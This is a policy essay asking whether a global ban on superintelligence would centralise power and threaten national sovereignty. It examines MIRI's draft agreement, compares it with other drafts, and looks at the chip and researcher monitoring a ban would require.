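# Would a global ban on dangerous AI centralise power and threaten national sovereignty?

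## What the objection claims and who makes it

Superintelligence is AI that would be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want an international agreement that bans developing it, and the steps leading to it, until stated conditions are met. They argue that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under human control. Opponents doubt the danger, or doubt that rival powers would sign. Their political objection is that a ban could work only through a global authority that outranks states, watches their citizens and keeps the technology for itself.

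Both sides set out their positions in autumn 2025. In October the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Liron Shapira read the text out in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of his debate podcast. The statement calls for a prohibition that would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not name a body to judge whether either condition is met.

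A month earlier Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN Security Council (Axios, 2025). He instead proposed a system rooted in national independence and sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", as AFP reported in the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*.

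Kratsios addressed the Council before the Statement existed, and the UN bodies then under discussion were much weaker than anything a ban would need. The General Assembly had just created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, as Secretary-General António Guterres told the same meeting (United Nations, *Open debate of the Security Council*). A government that finds too much central control in an advisory panel and a yearly meeting would find far more in a ban. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to write the US AI Action Plan, makes the fuller argument against a ban itself. He debated the Statement with Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on Shapira's podcast.

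### Five claims in one objection

The objection contains five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A ban needs an authority above states.
2. A ban hands control to the strongest states.
3. A ban needs mass surveillance.
4. A ban leaves one sanctioned group with a monopoly on the technology.
5. The powers created for a ban grow, and nobody can reverse them.

Some of these claims are in tension, so a critic can be right about one and wrong about another. An authority strong enough to overrule every state would also overrule the strongest, while a pact that two great powers police themselves would need no central authority.

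Kratsios is the main official making the claim about an authority above states. The United States made the same point in a 2025 statement to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. It said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty" and that efforts to control AI through the UN are "counterproductive". Part of the claim is legal, and a treaty's text will usually settle it by showing whether any body can bind a state against its will. The other part is a prediction that no weaker arrangement would hold, which can be tested only against the record of treaties on other dangerous technologies.

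The fear that a ban would favour the strong has supporters in rival camps. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries". Xi Jinping, speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said that its development should not be a solo performance by one country, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Many developing countries fear that they will miss out on the benefits of AI, and the UN gave this concern a session at its November 2026 safety summit (Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). None of these complaints is about a ban, but applied to one they become the fear that it would permanently divide countries into the permitted and the forbidden. States that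 already have the chips and expertise would keep their lead under supervision, while the rest would promise never to catch up. Whether this fear is justified depends on whether a ban binds the leaders as tightly as everyone else.

Official speeches say less about surveillance. Kratsios came closest in New Delhi, when he said that risk-focused policies raise the danger that AI tools "will be used for tyrannical control". Ball argued that because AI systems are so general, a regulator that licensed them would need either a very narrow remit or a very broad "projection of authority", and he doubted that the remit would stay narrow. How much inspectors would have to see depends on whether dangerous AI work needs large, visible installations or can run on ordinary computers.

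Ball also argued that a ban would create a monopoly, because someone must study advanced systems to find out whether they are safe, and a ban would reserve that work for a "specially sanctioned group", perhaps a "global governmental cartel". His argument has some force, because the Statement's conditions include scientific consensus, which has to come from research of some kind.

Tegmark had proposed a regulator that would work like drug licensing, with companies bringing evidence of safety to independent experts, and had said that such a law need not define superintelligence. Ball objected that political pressure would expand the regulator's powers. He argued that AI will upset many established interests, and he expected people protecting their jobs or markets to use the regime "as a cudgel" against changes unrelated to catastrophe. Both men were discussing a regulator inside one country.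 Whether the same pressures would act on an international body depends on how that body acquires new tasks and whether its members can block them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and favour a ban, reply briefly to the objection on the book's website. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, they point out that governments can already ban dangerous technology and have done so, for example with chemical weapons. They argue that one more ban would add little to the power of states that already regulate so much, and that nuclear arms treaties did not bring totalitarianism. They also argue that a ban today would not be very invasive, because building a leading AI system takes extraordinary numbers of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity. In a footnote, they add that governments could not build superintelligence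 either.

The reply is a good answer to the charge that a ban would give a government a new kind of power over its own citizens. It is a weaker answer to the international half of the objection, because a parliament can't forbid something in another country. It leaves open who would make another state comply, and by what right. The footnote answers the monopoly claim only if somebody can check that governments keep their word. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that in ten years meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop, if chips keep improving and research into algorithms continues. To stay mild, a ban must therefore restrain chip improvements and algorithm research too, so it would cover more than "a single research program", the phrase they use for what they want to restrict.

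### What states keep and what they give up

Four terms help to keep these arguments apart, and a block of flats offers an example of each.

Legal sovereignty is a state's right not to be bound by rules it has not accepted. Similarly, a homeowner who never joined the local owners' association is not bound by its rules.

Practical autonomy is what a state can actually decide for itself, given the power of other states and firms. Similarly, a person may have the right to choose any heating company, but that right is of little use if only one company has pipes in their street.

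Delegation means that states give an international body tasks and powers of its own, such as inspecting or setting an agenda. A building's owners delegate when they hire a managing agent to check the boilers and prepare their meetings.

Pooling means that states decide jointly under a rule that lets the others outvote any one of them. Owners of a shared building do this when they decide on roof repairs by majority vote, and an owner who voted against the repairs still has to pay her share.

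States can delegate authority without pooling it, which would mean giving up their individual vetoes. For example, an international inspectorate may have wide rights of entry but answer to a body that makes every decision unanimously.

The gap between legal sovereignty and practical autonomy matters because American officials use "sovereignty" for both. When they argue against the UN, they mean the right to refuse outside rules. To prospective customers, Michael Kratsios described "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He also promised them American-built infrastructure: "They build it; it's yours" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called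 for "innovation sovereignty" and argued against states trying to control every layer of their own supply chain, as Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that the US order on AI exports aims to have American technology and standards adopted worldwide to secure continued American dominance. A country that accepts the offer gives up no legal right but may end up with only one supplier.

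Supporters of international rules also appeal to sovereignty. At the Security Council, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned states not to cede their "collective human and national sovereignty" to companies or the models those companies deploy. He compares a treaty with a future in which companies make the decisions, whereas Kratsios compares it with governments deciding for themselves. Much of the disagreement about sovereignty is about which of these alternatives is realistic.

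A treaty limits what a state may do, but consenting to one is also an exercise of sovereignty. A bank will give someone a mortgage only if her signature binds her to repay it. Similarly, a state can offer its own restraint in exchange for a rival stopping a dangerous programme only if its promise is binding. By signing, it accepts less legal freedom and may gain security that it could not achieve alone, since its domestic laws cannot stop the rival. Even the US government, while rejecting global governance, joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the New Delhi summit's declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

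The argument from consent has limits, however. Consent means less when a state gives it under threat of sanctions or attack, when a majority can later rewrite the rules, or when leaving would be so damaging that no government could try. The argument doesn't apply at all to a state that never signed, yet such a state could still face enforcement. The example agreement that the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 provides for measures, up to military strikes, against a state working towards superintelligence.

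### Six questions for every case

The word "authority" covers anything from a secretariat that files reports to an army. Six questions make it possible to compare a draft ban with treaties already in force:

1. Who decides, and can the others outvote a state?
2. Who inspects, and can a state refuse?
3. Who enforces the rules: the international body, its members acting on their own, or nobody?
4. How do the rules change, and does a new duty need each state's agreement?
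5. How does a state leave, and what does leaving cost?
6. Have the powers grown since the agreement began?

The answers depend on whom the power is held over. A rule that protects one state can leave another without something it wants, as the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva showed in November 2026. Nearly 100 countries pressed for quick adoption of binding rules, but the convention under which they met requires every member to agree, and the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed (Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026)). The conference ended with two more years of talks and no commitment to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). No state lost any legal sovereignty, but a few military powers settled the outcome for the majority. Critics of a ban expect this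 kind of result from a strong authority, but here it happened because there was no such authority.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American position had not softened by November 2026. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). "SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general, so an American official who speaks of superintelligence may mean any kind of AI, including chatbots.

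The same applies to the US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in Beijing's text), which the two governments announced in late September after Trump and Xi met. Both governments' texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). China's Commerce Ministry said that the two countries had already held a first conversation on AI during their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

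In a speech in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China AI incident channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also hoped to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026); Sputnik is a Russian state outlet). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold. The announced plans include no votes, inspectors, penalties or prohibitions, and they neither delegate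 nor pool any authority.

Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, and that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The US can thus limit what happens in data centres in other countries without a treaty.

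China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The UN's own proposals remain modest. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and spoke of power passing from states to "a small number of companies and persons" (RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted credible, independent oversight, without assuming that one approach would suit every country (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). His envoy Amandeep Singh Gill had said beforehand that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Gill also pointed to a call by Norway and Finland, signed by 32 states and the European Commission, for control of the most advanced models.

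The calls for an outright ban came from campaigners and individual legislators. In September, Andrea Miotti urged governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). In November, US Representative Yassamin Ansari asked Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. President Macron of France proposed something between a ban and a declaration. In a video message to the Barbados summit, he argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. Such a condition would need no world authority, and it would put the most pressure on countries and firms that cannot do without those markets.

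## A drafted ban on superintelligence: who decides, who enforces and who can leave

The fullest published text of a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), an example agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It has fifteen articles, with notes on each. Governments would negotiate the real treaty, and the numbers in the draft are best guesses. The researchers accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The draft is still a good test of the objection, because anyone who writes a treaty has to decide who votes, while a call for a ban can leave that open.

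The ban works mainly by limiting how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22, while smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models must stay below 10^23. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the top limit. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient and requires monitoring of all but small sets of AI chips.

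### A council of two

All the parties form a coalition, which acts through two bodies. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of the technical body and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a site that another party suspects. Both members must agree to any new step. The Council may invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they have no vote. Only Council members pay into the regular budget.

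The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. It tracks chips, keeps a list of permitted training methods and draws up changes to the technical limits. A Director-General runs it for a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can recall them early. Either founder can veto the technical body's decisions.

In the previous section's terms, the United States and China delegate authority without pooling it, since neither can outvote the other. The remaining parties can't be outvoted either, but only because they have no vote. It is as if the two largest owners in a block of flats wrote the house rules and every other owner signed a contract to follow whatever those two agreed. Owners who sign consent to the procedure, but not to the particular rules it later produces.

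The Director-General has one power that does not need the founders' prior approval. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The text is unclear on whether a founder could veto the change within those thirty days.

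This emergency power exists because a limit on computation goes out of date as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold. Another such jump would let a run of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP match one that had needed 10^24. The draft restricts research to stop this progress, but its authors expect some to happen anyway. Any ban based on the size of training runs therefore needs somebody who can lower the limit, and may need them to do it fast.

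This clause gives some support to critics who expect the powers of a ban to grow. The Director-General can tighten three of the most important limits and create new technical divisions. The founders' vetoes strongly restrain that growth whenever it hurts one of them, but do little to restrain it when it hurts only other countries.

### Inspections that a founder can block

Any party can ask for a challenge inspection, but the Council must approve it by consensus. The state being inspected then has 24 hours to open the site, and meanwhile officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must accept the inspectors. A state faces at most 20 of these inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

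The draft does not require a Council member to recuse itself when the suspected site is its own. Either founder can therefore block an inspection on its own soil or an ally's. No other state can do that, although every inspected state has a say in who is on the inspection team.

The procedure for disputes has the same imbalance. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaint can go to the Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But a finding needs consensus, so the Council cannot find the United States or China in violation unless that country agrees.

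The founders face other checks. Their declared chip sites are continuously verified, like everyone else's. The technical body must also share everything it learns with both of them, and each uses its intelligence services to do its own verification. If Washington concludes that Beijing is cheating, it can respond without the Council's permission. This arrangement resembles the Cold War missile treaties, under which each side checked the other, and it may well satisfy the two founders. It does less for a third country without spy satellites. The duty to share everything covers only the United States and China, so that country would depend on what they or the technical body chose to tell it.

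### Who may use force

Article XII allows Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks on AI projects and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. Any party may take them against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, on "credible evidence" that it is working towards superintelligence or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, parties must first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

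A state that uses force must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. These are serious limits, but the state applies them itself, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. If the Council finds the action unjustified, it can penalise the state. Penalties require consensus, so a founder could block any penalty for its own strike.

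Two other clauses make the power broader than it first appears. Under the definitions, if someone develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits, the parties must presume that the aim is superintelligence. A state considering a strike would thus need evidence of a forbidden training run, but not of its purpose. Parties also agree not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. A country that joins therefore gives up, in advance, part of its right to object if another party bombs its data centre.

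A country that never joined has made no such promise. The draft bases action against it on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article preserves the right to respond if an armed attack occurs, and training an AI system is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. The draft therefore depends on a wider doctrine of pre-emptive self-defence, which many governments and lawyers reject. The ban conflicts most clearly with legal sovereignty when it is enforced against countries that never joined.

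Scher and colleagues reply that states use force against threats whether or not a treaty mentions it. This is reasonable, since the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 without any such clause. Similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated, but Scher and colleagues spelled it out because a clear threat deters better and a written rule can also set limits. Such a rule could restrain a middle-sized country that wanted an excuse to attack a neighbour, since the Council could punish it, but would do much less to restrain the two countries that control the Council.

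Under the draft, a small party has the same right as a large one to take Protective Actions, including against either founder. But few countries could destroy a data centre on another continent, and none could attack the United States or China without risking nuclear war.

### How the rules change and how a country leaves

Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. The Council must send the proposal to all parties with an explanation, and they may propose amendments of their own, which the Council can ignore. Every three years it must also invite all parties to a conference to review how the agreement is working, but the draft gives the conference no power to change anything. A country that joined a ban on large training runs could therefore be bound some years later by a ban that covers much more.

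A country's remaining protection is the right to leave. Article XV lets it withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, wording taken from older arms treaties. It must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must move all its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place under Council-approved control or permanently disable them. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions.

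Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they readily found in past treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice before withdrawal. They included the duties because a country could otherwise build up its chips while in the agreement, then withdraw and use them to start a race. They also considered harsher measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

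### A middle power joins, objects and tries to leave

A country with good universities and several data centres but no chip industry might want to train a language model for its own languages with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the prohibited level and a sixtieth of what DeepSeek-V3 used. According to the draft's notes, 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days on 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, so this run would take about five weeks on the same hardware. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

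Each country decides for itself whether to join. A country that refuses will struggle to buy AI chips, because members must normally refuse to sell them to non-members, and it may face sanctions. The United States and China would not face this choice, because they would have written the terms.

The country reports the training run to the technical body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the computation. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both physically at the data centre, must then approve it in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes without giving reasons, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. The country can raise a dispute, but an unresolved dispute goes to the Council, where the government whose inspector refused has a veto. The country could also ask the technical body for an exemption, which the draft allows for medical technology and other uses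 that the Director-General considers safe, but either founder could veto it.

An American company that wanted to do the same run would need a Chinese inspector's signature, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's. This is a large concession for both founders, but they can bargain with each other over approvals, while the middle power has none to offer.

Suppose that both inspectors approve the training run. Before it starts, researchers discover a much more efficient method, and the Director-General lowers the prohibited level from 10^24 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The run is now illegal for at least thirty days. The country planning it can object and ask for a hearing, but it cannot vote. To remain in force after the thirty days, the new limit needs the approval of both founders, the United States and China. Either could save the project by withholding approval, so the country's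 best strategy is to win the support of one of them.

If both founders approve the lower limit, the country may give notice to leave. Over the next year it must surrender or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including those it uses only to run existing AI systems. It may keep smaller sets of chips, and it could probably still rent computing power in member countries under their monitoring. A set of 16 H100s could complete the original run in five weeks. On a literal reading, though, the presumption about unauthorised training would then apply, and other countries could treat the run as an attempt to build superintelligence. A strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which would be hard to argue for a project this small.

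On paper, the United States and China have the same duties if they leave, but if one of them kept its chips, the others could force it to comply only through sanctions or a war with a nuclear power. The middle power has no comparable protection. It makes only two free decisions in the story, to join and to leave, and both have serious drawbacks.

### Do the reasons for this design hold up?

Scher and colleagues justify these rules mainly by arguing that a single breakout anywhere would endanger everyone, that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that the draft centralises only the few functions it must.

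The ban reaches countries that never joined because, if nobody could control a superintelligence, even one built outside the ban would be too many. By contrast, four states built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it, and the world has survived so far. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

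The argument depends on its premise about the danger, and governments may disagree about that in good faith. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that countries will join willingly once they understand the threat, and that force may be necessary against any that do not. They concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think those odds are badly wrong. Yet Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent, so a government that refused to join might hold a view close to that of many specialists. Even a 10 per cent risk would be a powerful reason for a ban, because the rest of the world would share the risk without having agreed to it. But that does not show that a government refusing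 to join is ignorant, and the draft provides no neutral body to settle the disagreement before somebody uses force.

The same argument counts against the founders' privileges. If one breakout is enough to kill everyone, inspections matter most in the countries with the most chips and the best researchers. Those countries are the two founders, and the draft lets them block challenge inspections at home. It relies on each to catch the other, which might work while they remain rivals. It would fail if they decided to relax the ban together, since they could amend it without anyone else's consent.

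The United States and China are clearly indispensable, since they lead in AI and neither would accept a rule that let other countries outvote it on a matter of survival. Scher and colleagues add that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve each change. These are reasons to give each founder a veto, but other countries could still have a say. Amendments could, for instance, require the consent of both founders and a majority of all parties. That would make the rules slower to change, though the Director-General's emergency power would still cover the most urgent cases.

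Taiwan and the Netherlands are also hard to replace. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Scher and colleagues expect that states with this kind of leverage may win seats on the Council. Taiwan's position would be especially awkward. They suggest it could follow the rules without being a party, as it already does with nuclear inspections. Unless Taiwan secured special terms, a larger training run there would then need written approval from an inspector sent by Beijing.

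The draft creates no world government, world army or global intelligence service. National authorities punish their own citizens, and companies may keep ownership of their chips. But the technical body does more than "a few functions" suggests. For example, it must approve every transfer of AI chips from larger clusters, and it decides which training methods are acceptable. Scher and colleagues say that parallel checks by the United States, China and possibly other Council members sacrifice "the smallest amount of autonomy". This is true for the countries that do the checking, but a weaker central body leaves the United States and China with more power over everyone else.

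A larger Council would help, and the draft leaves its eventual membership to negotiation. However, MIRI's later *Summary* describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. Adding a member would probably count as a change to the governance structure, which either founder could block. A new member would have a veto in the Council, but the articles on training runs and information-sharing name only the United States and China. Without further amendments, a third member would still need American and Chinese signatures for its own training runs and would have no matching power over theirs.

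Scher and colleagues also sketch one possible gradual path to the agreement. It starts with declarations by the two powers, followed by advance notice of large training runs and then binding limits. Other countries could join along the way, often by adopting formats that the first two had tested. These countries would have most influence before the final text was settled and while their signatures still mattered.

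### What other drafts do differently

Two other texts show how much of this design is optional. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and much of the same wording but a different system of government. An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also prohibits AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and calls for states to regulate those above 10^21.

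| | MIRI draft | Book website's draft | 2023 compute-cap treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main decisions | United States and China, by consensus | 15-member Council, usually by majority, and a conference of all parties | Yearly conference of all parties, with no voting rule |
| Medium-sized training runs | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Report to an agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | Regulation by each state |
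| Challenge inspections | Consensus of the Council | Majority of the Council | None yet; states promise to negotiate a protocol for outside investigators |
| Use of force | Any party, with review afterwards | Any party, with review afterwards | No clause; states report suspects to the UN Security Council |
| Amendments | Consensus of the Council | Any party can block | No procedure |
| Withdrawal | 12 months, with surrender or disabling of chips | 12 months, with surrender or disabling of chips | 6 months, with no surrender |

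The middle power would do better under the book website's draft. It could appeal against a long delay to its training run to the Council, where more than two countries would judge the case. It would vote in the conference that elects ten of the Council's fifteen members, and it might win a seat itself. It could also block any amendment to the articles. The Council could still lower the training limit by majority vote, but the United States or China might lose that vote too. Neither country alone could stop an inspection on its own soil.

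These gains for smaller countries come from a stronger international body. Under the draft on the book's website, the great powers would pool authority, and an international agency would become the main inspector. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies acknowledges that more centralisation requires more trust, and that governments may doubt the agency would stay independent of its most powerful members. So limiting great-power control tends to conflict with limiting the authority above states.

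Miotti's treaty avoids both problems for now by creating very little authority. Each state enforces the rules at home and reports its own large concentrations of chips. The parties promise to negotiate an international agency later to verify compliance and adjust the limits. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, which need not come from the leading AI powers. A country that objected could leave after six months and keep all its chips.

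This treaty intrudes much less on sovereignty, but it leaves the hardest decisions for later. Until the agency exists, a country has to trust what its rivals report. The treaty also has no agreed way to lower its limit when the yearly conference is divided. Suspected violations go to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto, so enforcement against one of them or a close ally would be unlikely. A government could also lawfully gather chips for years, then leave the treaty and use them.

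Any ban that is meant to last therefore takes some freedom from states. Somebody has to be able to lower the limit, outsiders have to be able to check what states report, and a country that leaves cannot be allowed to keep the means to start a race. Members would also need a plan for countries that stay outside, even if it is only to withhold chips. The two-country Council, the requirement for American and Chinese signatures, and amendments that bind countries without their consent are specific to the MIRI draft. Negotiators could remove all three and still have a ban, if Washington and Beijing were willing to share control.

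## What the drafted ban would watch inside each country

A treaty binds governments, but private companies own most AI chips and employ most leading AI researchers. To comply with a ban, each government would have to monitor its firms and citizens, and critics expect this to mean mass surveillance. Under the MIRI draft, most people would notice little at first, while AI researchers would come under close supervision. Whether the monitoring stayed that narrow would depend on how fast AI methods improved.

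### Chips and data centres

The draft requires any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a facility that the government has declared to the technical body. Smaller sets can stay where they are, because their owners would need years to reach the prohibited training level of 10^24 FLOP, although they could secretly pass the approval level of 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach the approval level in about a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level.

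Few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, but a university department with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold and have to register them. It might then have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Governments would also have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, to stop anyone building a large cluster from small purchases. Scher and colleagues have in mind sales of more than one H100 or its equivalent, so a small firm that bought two such chips could appear in an official record.

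Inside a declared facility, inspectors may use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and ask what the chips are doing. They can rerun the work to check the answer. If they still can't be sure, the operator must switch the chips off. These checks are meant to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model, such as a chatbot that answers questions. But the monitored chips also process users' conversations. For training runs that need approval, the developer must also show the technical body all its training data, which may include health records or bank details. The draft requires supervised access and a log of who saw what, and it bars inspectors from taking data off the site.

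Finding undeclared chips is harder, and the methods depend on the size of the cluster. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether these methods would reveal clusters of 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For clusters that small, they rely on sales records, informants, black-market monitoring and sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers. A search for 20 chips therefore soon extends to individual buyers, technicians and repair shops, whereas satellites can monitor a large data centre without tracking particular people. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest.

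### Researchers

To keep the limits on chips from going out of date, Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. The technical body sorts such research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and banned work, which they must prevent. Nobody may fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted.

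The draft would require each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. For international checks, it suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, with the home government allowed to observe. It also suggests monitoring where these researchers work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

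Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They reached the 5,000 estimate by adding up the 2,708 people credited on six major models and allowing for companies that publish no such lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main hardware companies employ around a million people, though only a few thousand may be crucial. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

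The draft's wording covers far more people than the 5,000. It allows interviews and employment monitoring for anyone who once worked on a restricted topic or now works in an "adjacent" area. Trying to improve general-purpose models is a restricted topic, and a large share of the 70,000 conference-goers have probably done that. The opening rules would not apply this monitoring to the tens of millions, but that many people could matter if useful research needed only basic skills and a cheap computer.

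The monitoring would be intrusive for the people it covers. The draft says reports should protect researchers' privacy as far as possible, but the technical body must share everything with the two founders, with no exception for interviews. Interview notes on a Brazilian researcher could therefore reach the intelligence services of two foreign countries.

American law offers a precedent for the research ban. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before it could reach the Supreme Court.

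### How fast the limits go out of date

Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. Work that needs 16 chips today will fit on one after log(16)/log(*r*) years, and work that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 after log(100)/log(*r*) years. Scher and colleagues use *r* = 3, which gives about 2.5 and 4.2 years. After 2.5 years, a single chip costing roughly $30,000 could do what 16 do today. After 4.2 years, 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what now takes them two years.

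Newer estimates suggest faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single capability scale. They modelled capability as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the training computation, *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

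That result is fragile because the value of *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, of four models each. Two families imply a yearly fall of four- or fivefold, but the third implies twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

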